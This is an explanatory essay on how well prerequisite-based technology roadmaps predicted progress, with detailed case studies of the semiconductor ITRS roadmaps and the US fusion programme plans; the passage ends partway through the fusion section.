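# How well technology roadmaps that list required breakthroughs have tracked actual progress

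## What is a prerequisite-based roadmap, and how can one be scored afterwards?

A technology roadmap is a dated plan for reaching a technical goal. Companies, industries and governments draw up roadmaps to decide which research to fund and in what order. Many roadmaps also list prerequisites, the achievements a technology needs before it can exist, and often identify one as the obstacle holding up the rest. A plan or forecast with such a list is a prerequisite-based roadmap.

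Researchers have written such lists for computer chips, fusion power, sequencing the human genome, and emulating a whole brain in software. For artificial intelligence, they have listed what machines still lack, and AI developers now keep lists of dangerous abilities that would require them to add safeguards if they appeared. Funding and precautions depend on these lists. Enough of the older ones have passed their target dates that we can check whether the obstacles they named were the real ones.

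Forecasters more often use one of two other methods to predict when a technology will arrive. Trend extrapolation extends the curve of a quantity that people have measured for years, such as the number of components on a chip. An expert survey asks specialists for a year and reports the spread of answers. Neither method requires anyone to state what has to happen before the technology arrives. If a fusion researcher answers "2050", nobody can tell whether the researcher is worried about materials, plasma or budgets, and there is little to check before 2050. A roadmap that lists prerequisites lets readers check each item and notice errors early. But it also makes more claims that may be false, and the longer the list, the more likely it is to contain an error.

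*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, uses the example of a fuel-efficient car to show how planners derive such a list. The planners first turn the need into requirements with targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Next they pick the technology areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and work out what each must deliver, such as a certain vehicle weight or a certain speed for the computer that adjusts the engine. Only after these steps do they compare rival technologies and estimate when each will mature. The finished report should also name the "show-stoppers", or factors that would make the whole plan fail, and the areas that the planners left out.

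### A short history of the practice

Engineers developed the method, and academics took it up late. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace it to NASA, where a 1963 chart set out a "coarse roadmap" from flights in Earth orbit to manned operations on other planets. The electronics company Motorola used roadmaps in the 1970s to match its research spending to its product plans, and popularized the method with a 1987 article. Motorola's first published example covered car radios and looked ten years ahead, according to the Institute for Manufacturing (2020) at Cambridge. Motorola's planners also attached a minority report so that promising ideas that lacked consensus would still reach senior managers.

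Whole industries then began to make roadmaps. In 1987 SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, began holding planning workshops. Spencer and Seidel give an insider's account of what came next in *International Technology Roadmaps*. A government-backed workshop in 1991 examined whether American firms could bring forward a particular generation of chips to 2000. The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over, and in November 1992 its 11 working groups listed what five successive generations would need, out to 2007. European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined in 1998. The resulting International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) ran from 1999 to 2015.

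Governments adopted the format for other sectors. Kerr and Phaal count 40 roadmaps that the Canadian industry ministry co-sponsored between 1995 and 2011, involving more than 2,700 companies. Japan's economy ministry has issued roadmaps regularly since 2005. An early example is an American fusion plan from 1977. Unusually, its planners drew cautious, aggressive and accelerated timetables on one chart, which showed that the date depended on how much effort the country chose to make.

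Planners can work backwards from a chosen target, or forwards from existing technology to see what it might make possible. A European association of research managers drew this distinction in a 1997 guide, which Kerr and Phaal summarise. Backward planning produces the clearest lists of prerequisites, but its dates depend as much on the target as on any estimate of how long the work will take.

### Prerequisites, bottlenecks and targets on a building site

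A prerequisite is a condition without which the goal cannot be reached. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which teaches scheduling with the example of building a house, distinguishes two kinds of ordering. Hard logic is an order the work itself requires, such as waiting for poured concrete to cure. Preferential logic is an order that merely suits the managers. The difference is plain on a building site but often unclear in research, where planners may write down their preferred route as though it were the only one.

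A list is sufficient if completing everything on it produces the house. A list can be insufficient even if every item on it is necessary. For example, the builder may have forgotten the water connection, which is then an omitted prerequisite. A bypassed prerequisite is a listed item that turned out not to be needed because another route was found, as when the builder plans for a carpenter to cut the roof timbers on site but a factory delivers the roof ready-made. A milestone is an observable event that people take as a sign that a prerequisite has been met, such as an inspector's signature on the wiring. It is evidence rather than proof, because inspectors can approve bad wiring.

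The binding bottleneck is the prerequisite that is in fact holding up the goal. In GAO's example, workers first lay the floors (6 days), then fit the kitchen cabinets (2 days) and the laundry room cabinets (1 day) side by side, and finally set the plumbing fixtures (3 days). The interior therefore takes

6 + max(2, 1) + 3 = 11 working days.

Finishing the laundry room faster does not shorten the project. Saving one day in the kitchen cuts the total to 10 days, but the two rooms then take equally long, so saving more time in the kitchen alone does not help. GAO calls the longest chain of tasks the critical path and warns that it changes as work proceeds. The path may include a dull task such as staff training and exclude one that managers consider important. The calculation is also invalid if the schedule omits tasks. This is a problem for research lists, because one omission can lead planners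 to the wrong bottleneck even if every listed item is necessary.

People and money can also be constraints. GAO shows a plan in which the two owners of the house choose all their subcontractors at once. The tasks are in a logical order, but the two owners would have to do 40 hours of work between them in a single day. Spreading the choices over two weeks would not delay the project, because the building permit takes 20 days anyway.

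A date in a plan can be a target, which people are asked to meet, or a forecast of when they will finish. A builder may write June into the contract and privately expect August. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* separates the two by having managers keep a baseline schedule as the target and compare the latest forecast dates with it. Technology roadmaps, however, often print a single column of dates. Spencer and Seidel recount that when chip planners met in 1994, many experts doubted that the historical pace of improvement could last another 15 years, but the organisers kept that pace because the participants could not agree on a slower one. An edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS) from before 2011 justified its top-level numbers partly as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the caution of the specialist groups. By the 2011 edition, the industry was describing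 the exercise as less a forecast than a guide to where research should go, and the numbers printed in red were only warnings. Scoring these tables as plain predictions therefore treats the numbers as claims that their makers did not quite make.

### Five scoring questions

The same five questions apply to every roadmap, whatever its field.

1. Was each listed item needed? The evidence is the route by which people actually reached the goal. If nobody has reached it, an item can fail, because work has gone past the point it was supposed to block, but it cannot yet pass.

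2. Was the item named as the bottleneck really binding? If engineers solved it and the goal arrived soon afterwards, probably yes. If they solved it and the goal stayed away for years, something else was in the way. The question concerns what would have happened had that one item come sooner, so the answer always involves some inference.

3. Was anything bypassed or omitted? Wording matters a good deal here. Garcia and Bray insist on starting from a need, and treat lightweight composites as only one possible way to an efficient car. A planner who lists "a composite body" risks a bypass. One who lists "a lighter car" is safer but has told the engineers less, and deserves less credit for being right.

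4. Were the dates right? A date needs a comparison with what a cheap method would have produced at the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, suggests a simple poll of educated people or a straight extension of the earlier trend.

5. Did the assumptions about money hold? Planners who tie a date to a budget are making a conditional forecast. If the money never came, the date remains untested, and its passing reveals little about the science.

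A roadmap can predict the completion date correctly and still be wrong about which steps are required. Suppose a builder's plan says the house can't be finished until a carpenter builds the roof, but the builder uses a ready-made roof instead and finishes on the promised day. The plan worked for a client who only wanted to know when to move in, but it would have misled someone who was watching for the carpenter as a sign that the house was nearly done. People use lists of dangerous AI abilities in this second way, as signs to watch for.

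### Why the scoring is hard

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser, who tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, cites a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The prediction came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to score. Planners can also relax a goal afterwards, so a scorer has to judge them against the goal as they first stated it.

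Most forecasters also left out how confident they were. This matters because being right half the time is a fair result for someone who claimed even odds but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. Roadmaps for science and innovation policy also rarely state the limits of the data or analysis they rest on, according to O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston's *Agile Roadmapping* (2021).

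Revising a roadmap is sensible planning, but it also makes scoring harder, because later editions draw on knowledge the planners lacked when they made their first forecasts. The chip industry issued a full new edition of the ITRS every second year, with corrections in between. In 1992 the American chip planners gave the diameter of future silicon wafers as anything from 200 to 400 millimetres, and two years later they settled on 300. A scorer who read only the 1994 edition would credit them with a precision they had lacked in 1992. The fairest practice is to score each claim as it first appeared and note when the planners changed it.

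Scoring is harder still because a roadmap can alter the events it describes. The 1992 chip planners concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board ordered new work in those areas the following year. If a predicted obstacle in one of those areas then never appeared, the warning might have been mistaken, or it might have led to work that removed the obstacle, and the outcome alone can't show which. A roadmap can also help make its predicted dates come true. The 2011 ITRS conceded that there was some truth in calling the roadmap a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies used its numbers to measure themselves against one another. Records of who spent what, and for what stated reason, help to separate these possibilities, though seldom completely.

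Finally, the surviving documents are not a random sample, because companies keep most of their plans private and lose many of the rest. Kerr and Phaal found good roadmaps from 1983 in the archives of the engineering firm Rockwell, yet a 2003 article reported that Rockwell's senior managers first learned of roadmapping on a visit to Motorola in 1995. Famous successes and failures are the easiest to find. Muehlhauser notes that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to cite a few prescient examples, while sceptics cite a few disasters.

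### Four cases with different money, markets and science

Semiconductors, fusion, genomics and whole brain emulation each have a written list of prerequisites old enough to compare with what happened. The fields also differ in the conditions that might make such a list succeed or fail.

| Case | Funding | Market demand | Scientific uncertainty when the lists were written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Companies, with government help | Very strong and continuous | Moderate: the product already worked and had to shrink |
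| Fusion power | Mainly governments, at levels that changed with politics | None until a plant works, then competition with other power sources | High: no device had produced net energy |
| Genomics | A large public programme, later with a private rival | Mostly from researchers at first | Moderate: sequencing worked, but slowly and at great cost |
| Whole brain emulation | No dedicated programme on the scale of the goal | None for the finished product | Very high: nobody knew how much detail of a brain a copy must capture |

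Chip makers could pay for each step on their roadmap with sales from the one before, an advantage the other three fields lacked. Spencer and Seidel put worldwide chip sales at more than $135 billion for 1995, after several decades of growth above 15% a year. If the chip lists turn out to be the most accurate, part of the reason may be this revenue rather than the planners' foresight. In fusion, by contrast, both the budget and the physics were in doubt, so a missed milestone can be blamed on either. Four hand-picked cases can show how lists go wrong, but measuring how often they do requires larger collections of forecasts.

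## Did the semiconductor roadmaps name the walls that stopped progress?

Chip makers revised their shared roadmap for more than twenty years, and nearly all of its dates have passed, which makes it the fullest record of planners trying to name obstacles in advance. The chip makers named most of the obstacles correctly, some a decade ahead. They were worse at predicting when each would start to matter, and they kept publishing clock speed numbers that their own analysis of heat contradicted.

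### How the tables and the red cells worked

Every roadmap, from the first American edition in 1992 to the last edition of the international ITRS, looked 15 years ahead. A summary table listed what the leading chips would need in each period, including the smallest features a factory could print, the number of memory bits on a chip, the supply voltage and the clock speed. A date in the table meant the year in which the first two companies would be making 10,000 parts a month. Specialist groups then worked out what their fields had to deliver to meet the table's requirements. For the 2001 edition, 839 volunteers in 12 groups did this work, according to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001).

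The planners coloured a cell in these tables white if engineers already had a manufacturable solution and were improving it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one. People in the industry called a stretch of red cells the "red brick wall". In his lecture *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), the chair of the roadmap's design group, defined a red brick differently, as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

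A red cell in the tables could mean that the planners expected the industry to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, by a method that nobody yet trusted. It could also mean that they expected nobody ever to reach it, because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. Red therefore marked an unsolved problem, but only sometimes one that the planners expected to halt the industry.

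According to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, planners could look this far ahead because almost every number followed from one variable, the size of the features. A simple formula turned a planned size into the required voltages, speeds and thicknesses. Engineers also understood their existing materials well enough to see where the formula would require more than those materials could deliver.

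### Why small transistors began to overheat

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a strip of silicon underneath, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension, and the voltage, by the same factor. If the factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up half the area, switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many fit in the same space, so the chip does far more work and gives off no more heat.

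The heat that switching produces in a given area is proportional to the number of transistors, the capacitance of each (how much charge it must move per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. Under Dennard's rule, each new generation multiplies the heat by

2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 1.

The industry had not kept to the rule. By the figures in ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter on processors and other leading products, voltage had been falling only to 0.85 of its previous value in each generation, while clock speed had doubled. If the same share of transistors is active, that gives

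2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2,

so the heat from each square centimetre roughly doubled every generation.

Leakage kept engineers from simply lowering the voltage. A transistor is never completely off, and one that switches on at a lower voltage also lets more current through when it should be off. Electrons also pass straight through the insulator once it is less than about 2 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). A leaky chip drains its battery and heats up even when it is idle. The planners knew this and accepted a good deal of leakage for the sake of speed. In the 2001 figures that Kahng presented, the permitted leakage of fast transistors rose a hundredfold between 2001 and 2007.

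### The 1992 table against history

The 1992 planners set a feature size for every third year up to 2007. Kyu lists when the leading microprocessor processes arrived.

| Target in the 1992 table | Target year | What arrived, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 micrometres | 1995 | 0.35 in March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 0.25 in January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 0.18 in October 1999 |
| 0.12 | 2004 | 0.13 in July 2001 |
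| 0.10 | 2007 | 0.09 in May 2004 |

By January 2006 production had reached 0.065 micrometres (65 nanometres), much smaller than the target for 2007. The comparison is a little rough, because generation names gradually became labels rather than measurements. In 2001 the planners based the name on the line spacing of memory chips, while processor gates were already much shorter.

These dates were accurate, but they show little foresight. Spencer and Seidel note that the feature sizes in the table followed the historical trend, which at the time meant a new generation every three years. The planners therefore used the same simple extrapolation that a scorer would use as a baseline for comparison. The industry then moved to a two-year cycle, which the planners had not foreseen.

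The memory figures were much too high. The planners expected chips to go from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007, a factor of about 1,000. Shrinking the features from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres would supply a factor of 25, enlarging the chips from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres would supply another 7.6, and better cell designs would have to supply the remaining factor of about 5. Memory makers shrank the features early, but they found that small chips were the profitable ones. The 1992 table had left out whether anyone would buy a memory chip of 1,000 square millimetres. By the time Allan (2010) presented the next set of ITRS figures, the plan was for memory chips of less than 60 square millimetres that doubled their capacity every three years instead of quadrupling it. Chips of 16 gigabits reached volume production only in the second half of the 2010s, about a decade late.

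Forecasts of processor size changed in a similar way. The 1992 planners expected processors to reach 1,250 square millimetres by 2007. The 2001 planners expected desktop processors to stay at 140 square millimetres and server processors at 310 for all 15 years of their roadmap, because extra circuits would cost too much or overheat.

The planners did better on wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. In 1994 they settled on 300-millimetre wafers for generations starting in 2001, and they were right about both the size and the date.

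### The red brick wall of 2005, then 2003

The 1999 edition showed a wall of red, marking unsolved problems, at the 100-nanometre generation, projected for 2005. The 2001 edition moved the wall to 2003 because companies had sped up and would reach the same problems sooner.

The gate insulator was among the hardest of these problems. The 1999 planners wanted a layer for 2005 that was electrically equivalent to 1.0–1.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide, the material then in use, but silicon dioxide that thin leaks current badly. A material with a higher dielectric constant (written κ or k) gives the gate the same control over the silicon from a thicker layer, and the extra thickness blocks the leak. Engineers were already studying such high-κ insulators in the mid-1990s. Because the planners had specified an electrical effect and left the material open, the new insulator counted as meeting the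 requirement instead of bypassing it.

The 2001 planners expected low-power chips, such as those in phones, to need high-κ insulators first, in about 2005. Kahng's lecture dated the need in fast processors to 2007 or later. Intel introduced the insulators in its 45-nanometre processors for computers and servers in late 2007. (Kyu dates the 45-nanometre generation to November 2008, a year after Intel's first products.) Phone chips followed in the early 2010s. The planners correctly identified a prerequisite and dated it well for fast processors, but they got the order of the two markets wrong.

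The old insulator lasted longer than the planners had predicted, and the 90- and 65-nanometre generations both went into production with it. Engineers largely stopped thinning it and made transistors faster in other ways. Intel, for example, strained the silicon crystal in its 90-nanometre transistors so that current flowed more easily. Kahng had listed better current flow among the key needs, so this approach did not surprise the planners either.

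The roadmap was also right about the step after that. Its 2001 edition predicted in the foreword that new materials would extend the flat transistor for another five to ten years, and that a design with the gate wrapped around a raised fin of silicon might enter production by about 2007. Intel introduced fins in its 22-nanometre processors in 2012, five years after that date and eleven years after the foreword.

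### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes each second. The 2001 roadmap listed speeds of 1,684 megahertz (MHz) for 2001, 3,990 for 2004, 6,739 for 2007 and 28,751 for 2016. In late 2004, Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz (4,000 MHz) Pentium, which would have roughly matched the roadmap's figure for that year. *Intel's Barrett*, by Gibson and Lundquist, describes the company's turn towards multicore chips, which carry several processors.

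The forecasts kept rising after that. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, DeBenedictis, who joined the ITRS in 2005, compared three later editions of the roadmap with the processors on sale in 2014.

| Edition | Clock speed forecast | For the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 19.3 GHz | 2013 |
| 2003 | 22.9 GHz | 2013 |
| 2005 | 28.4 GHz | 2014 |
| 2007 | 7.9 GHz | 2014 |
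| Processors on sale | 4.0 GHz | 2014 |

The 2005 forecast of clock speed was about seven times too high. In 2007 the planners restarted the series from 4.7 GHz and cut its growth from about 17% a year to about 8%, or at most 1.25 times per three-year generation. The new forecast, shown in the table as 7.9 GHz, was still twice the real figure. Even the 4.7 GHz starting point matched only a few server processors, since Intel's ordinary chips ran at about 3 GHz.

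The earlier editions show a more complicated history of the heat problem than the 2007 edition suggests. The 2007 edition described the limit on power as an additional one that the planners now recognised, which can give the impression that they had not seen the problem coming.

In 2001 the planners explained that clock speed had doubled in each generation for two equally important reasons. Transistors had become faster, and designers had divided the work into shorter steps, so fewer transistors had to switch in sequence during each clock cycle. The planners gave three reasons why designers would soon have to stop shortening the steps. Clock pulses cannot be made arbitrarily short, each further division adds some overhead, and basic operations such as adding two long numbers need a minimum time. The planners did not include heat among these reasons, and therefore assumed that the steps would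 stop getting shorter at the 90-nanometre generation but that the gains from faster transistors would continue to 2016.

Yet in the same chapter the planners calculated that processors built in the usual way would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20 times over by the end of the period. They also described a solution, in which two processors running at half the speed and half the voltage do the work of one using a quarter of the power. They expected the number of processors on a chip to double every generation. The 2003 edition of *System Drivers* added heat to the listed reasons, as something that discouraged very fine step-cutting, and ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) repeated this. The calculation did not include a ceiling on total power until 2007.

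The 2005 edition is the hardest to defend. A year after Intel's cancellation, the planners assumed even shorter steps, which raised the forecast by a third. They also cut the expected power overshoot from more than 20 times to nearly 4 times. Much of that reduction probably came from assuming better cooling, since they expected future packages to shed 200 watts per square centimetre, while the 2001 planners had allowed 50.

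They already had a more cautious forecast. An update in 2000 included a scenario "without innovation", in which clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 2001 speeds, this gives 3.4 GHz in 2005, close to the actual figure, and just under 10 GHz in 2014.

The optimistic numbers also affected other requirements in the roadmap. The 2001 planners acknowledged that people had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to very thin insulators and large leakage currents. Some of the red cells were therefore requirements for a clock speed that nobody ended up wanting. DeBenedictis says that customers forced the change by refusing chips that gave off more than about 200 watts. Muehlhauser had more often heard that the industry itself chose multicore as the quickest way to keep performance growing. In both accounts,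 the limit was the amount of heat that people would pay to remove, which the forecasts left out until 2007.

### Obstacles that arrived late or not at all

Lithography is the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths, and planners repeatedly expected conventional light to reach its limit. In 1987 the SEMATECH workshop on lithography listed X-rays as an option for 0.35-micrometre features. According to Spencer and Seidel, nobody at the workshop planned to use the existing ultraviolet lamps for features that small, and the industry decided to do so only in 1994. That same year the planners again predicted a move away from light but had no favourite to replace it. In 2001 they expected conventional light to reach its limit at the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010, and named extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and electron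 beams as candidates to follow.

Factories kept using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and later printed the densest layers in several passes. The planners listed neither technique among the grand challenges of the 2001 edition, where they discussed a new 157-nanometre light source that the industry soon abandoned. Chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume production in about 2019. Today's most advanced chips depend on these machines, so the planners were right that EUV would be needed, but they expected to need it about nine years too early.

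The industry never needed the next size of wafer. The 2001 planners expected factories to convert to 450-millimetre wafers in about 2013, twelve years after the move to 300. Allan's 2010 plan scheduled pilot lines for 2012, with production between 2014 and 2016. Chip makers shelved the project in the mid-2010s because equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory for an uncertain saving. The planners had derived the size from historical trends, and this method led them to list a past habit of the industry as a requirement for the next generation of chips.

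The insulation between the wires on a chip also missed the roadmap's targets without stopping progress. A lower dielectric constant lets signals travel faster. The 1999 planners asked for a constant of 2.7–3.5 in 2002, 1.6–2.2 in 2005 and less than 1.5 in 2008. According to a report in Semiconductor Digest on the 2001 edition, the planners had already relaxed the later targets, partly because designers had found better ways to arrange the layers of wiring. Solid insulators in volume production have stayed above 2 ever since.

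Flash memory keeps its data without power. The 2001 planners foresaw that thinner insulators would make its cells lose data, and they expected new materials to solve the problem. New materials did help, but the larger change came in 2013, when manufacturers began stacking layers of cells on top of one another. This let them add capacity without making each cell smaller.

### Did the roadmap help to remove the walls?

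Paolo Gargini, who chaired the ITRS for much of its existence, has argued that a red cell gave laboratories ten years' notice and that the research was ready when the factories needed it.

The clearest evidence that planning influenced research comes from before 1992. At a SEMATECH workshop in the late 1980s, planners concluded that chips with more than two layers of wiring would need each insulating layer to be flat. Spencer and Seidel trace SEMATECH's focus on polishing wafers to that conclusion. By 2001 leading chips had seven layers of wiring. Spencer and Seidel also report that the American government used the roadmap to set research priorities, and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around it. The evidence that the roadmap influenced research is weaker for high-κ insulators, because companies whose transistors leaked had a strong reason to look for a new material even without a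 roadmap.

Kyu examined the published editions of the roadmaps for signs of influence. He found that they listed the needed technologies and included assessments of how ready the candidates were, but had no plans for doing the research and didn't account for how markets behaved. Kyu likens them to advice from expert consultants.

The same roadmaps, backed by the same companies, set targets for feature size, clock speed, wafer diameter and wire insulation. Feature size ran ahead of plan, clock speed stalled at a small fraction of its target, and the 450-millimetre wafer never came. Publishing a target was therefore not enough to bring it about. A shared target probably helped companies coordinate where physics allowed progress and sales of the product paid for it, but it had little effect where either condition was missing.

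Critics make the opposite complaint, that the planners clung to targets they should have known were out of reach. *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe* reports that the computer scientist David Patterson called the clock forecasts "faith-based science" and admitted he had shared the faith. The planners' defence, that the numbers were targets, answers only part of this complaint. In the 2001 edition they warned that treating every number as sure to happen would be a serious mistake, but they also described the dates in the tables as their current best estimates. The critics are right about clock speed, at least for the editions of 2001 to 2005. They are not right about feature size, where people who predicted that the targets would be missed were usually wrong.

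### How the chip roadmaps score

The chip planners did well at identifying which breakthroughs were needed. New gate insulators, a new transistor shape and a successor to conventional lithography all proved necessary, though larger wafers did not. The planners did less well at identifying which item would limit progress. The industry got past the "red brick wall" without stopping, but heat ended an important trend. The planners had calculated the heat limit correctly, then left it out of their headline numbers. When the industry bypassed a listed item, it was usually by finding a cheaper way to extend the use of equipment that factories already owned. Most of what the roadmaps missed concerned what customers would pay for.

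The roadmaps' target dates were too late for feature size and too early for nearly everything else. Their clock speed forecast was still better than extrapolating the past trend. Doubling every two years from 2001 would have given more than 100 GHz by 2013, while the planners predicted 19 GHz. Listing the physical reasons for a slowdown improved the forecast, even though the planners left out the most important one.

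The assumption that the industry could afford new factories held, but for fewer and fewer companies. Kyu reports that the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. In 2001 the planners had found it difficult to imagine the industry affording such increases for another 15 years. Only the largest manufacturers kept making the most advanced chips.

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS and issued its first full report in 2017. Its timetable has also slipped, according to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a follow-up to a 2021 essay on computing trends, although other kinds of gains have partly made up for the delay. Main-memory chips are still getting denser, but much more slowly than before. The fast memory cells inside processors have almost stopped shrinking, and the follow-up leaves open whether that will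 last.

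## Did fusion miss its dates for want of money or for want of knowledge?

Unlike chip makers, fusion researchers have had nothing to sell, so until recently they depended on governments for nearly every large machine. In 1976 American planners therefore wrote a separate timetable for each of several levels of funding. Congress never funded the faster timetables, and the planners' defenders blame the budget for the fact that nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. But the machines that governments did fund also ran late, which suggests that physics and engineering would have delayed even a fully funded programme, probably by a decade or more.

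### What a fusion plant needs

In fusion, light atomic nuclei join to form a heavier one and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. Nearly all designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this pair fuses most easily.

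The plasma must also be dense enough, and keep its heat for long enough. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from an American think tank, describes the usual measure of progress, the triple product:

density × temperature × confinement time.

Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heaters stopped. A deuterium–tritium plasma needs a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹ to keep itself hot. For example, a plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 15 kiloelectronvolts (about 170 million degrees) needs a confinement time of 2 seconds. Most researchers try to confine the plasma with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

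The gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy and can stay in the plasma to heat it, while neutrons escape with the rest. At Q = 1, called breakeven, the helium therefore heats the plasma only a fifth as much as the external heaters do. At Q = 5 the two sources heat it equally, and physicists call a plasma above that level a burning plasma. At ignition, the helium provides enough heat that the heaters can be turned off.

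Besides a hot plasma, a fusion power plant needs a supply of tritium and metal that can withstand neutrons. Escaping neutrons knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal, which swells and turns brittle. Tritium hardly exists in nature, and half of it decays every 12 years. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so designers surround the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which absorbs neutrons and produces tritium. Some neutrons always miss the lithium, so many designs add beryllium or lead to multiply them. The blanket also has to carry the heat to the turbines.

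### Five budgets and five dates

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five "logics", each combining a level of funding with a date for a demonstration power plant.

| Logic | Demonstration plant | Cost from fiscal 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Perhaps never | No total given |
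| II: moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V: maximum effective effort | 1990 | 20.1 |

Faster schedules cost less up to Logic IV, because each extra year added the cost of running the laboratories. Going faster raised the cost only in Logic V, the crash programme.

The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. Under it, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981, an ignition test machine in 1985, an engineering test reactor in 1988, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration plant in 1998. The planners also worked backwards from the finished plant to identify 21 "major program elements". Four concerned plasma physics and 17 covered engineering and economics, including magnets, blankets, tritium, materials and maintenance.

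The planners also allowed for uncertainty in the science and engineering. A review in 1979 would rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor, and the next machine would depend on the rating. Under the same aggressive logic, the demonstration plant could arrive in 1995 if results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing.

But the timetable left almost no time to learn from one machine before starting on the next. Work on the experimental power reactor would begin in 1985, the year the ignition machine started up, and work on the demonstration plant would begin the year the experimental reactor started up. Officials would have to choose the ignition machine in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run.

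### What Congress paid

Congress at first supported the ambition with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of October 1980, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort and a demonstration plant by about 2000. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that the energy crisis was ending just as President Carter signed the Act, and that the government never carried it out. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 had guided the programme "until the past few years" and that the need had become less urgent.

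The table compares the Logic III budget with what the programme received. The last column adjusts for consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Logic III plan (millions of 1978 dollars) | Actual (millions, in dollars of the year) | Actual as a share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 304 | 316 | About 110% |
| 1984 (the peak) | 648 | 469 | About 45% |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 365 | About 15% |
| 1996 | 852 | 244 | About 12% |

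The drop between fiscal 1995 and 1996 came when Congress was trying to balance the federal budget. Fusion Energy Base, a website that tracks the industry, reports that the department put the cut at 32% and that officials then changed the programme's goal from developing an energy source to studying plasma science. It also reports that Congress then had TFTR shut down and, in 1998, took the United States out of ITER, the international reactor project.

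A new plan had failed in the meantime. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) set out a path to a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. It assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, but the actual 1996 budget was $244 million.

### The case that money was missing

TFTR started in 1982, about a year and a half late, so the 1976 planners had judged its construction time fairly well. After that the United States built none of the larger machines in the sequence, so it could not learn from them. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory in California finished a large magnetic mirror, a rival to the tokamak, but officials mothballed it the next day and cancelled it in 1986 without running an experiment. Dean argues in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years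 and that the government lacked the will to pay for it.

The best example is the Compact Ignition Tokamak, proposed in the mid-1980s for about $0.7 billion. In *50 Years of Fusion Research*, Meade (2009) uses later knowledge to calculate that it would have reached Q = 35. Dean and Meade both spent their careers promoting fusion, and neither can test this claim. But Meade's estimate assumes slightly worse confinement than the standard formula predicts.

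The same example also supports the view that fusion was held back by a lack of knowledge. According to Meade, the Energy Department withdrew the machine in 1989 because nobody could guarantee that it would ignite. If the physics had been settled, its supporters would have had a better case for the money.

### Surprises in both directions

In the early 1970s theorists feared that instabilities caused by particles trapped in the weaker parts of the magnetic field would stop tokamaks from getting hot enough. That fear eased in 1978, when researchers heated a plasma to 5.8 kiloelectronvolts under conditions where the instabilities should have appeared.

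Confinement then turned out worse than expected. In small tokamaks heated only by the current through the plasma, confinement had appeared to improve steeply with size and density. In 1981 researchers added powerful particle beams and found that the harder they heated the plasma, the faster it lost heat. Meade recalls that this threatened the big tokamaks then under construction and any reactor based on them.

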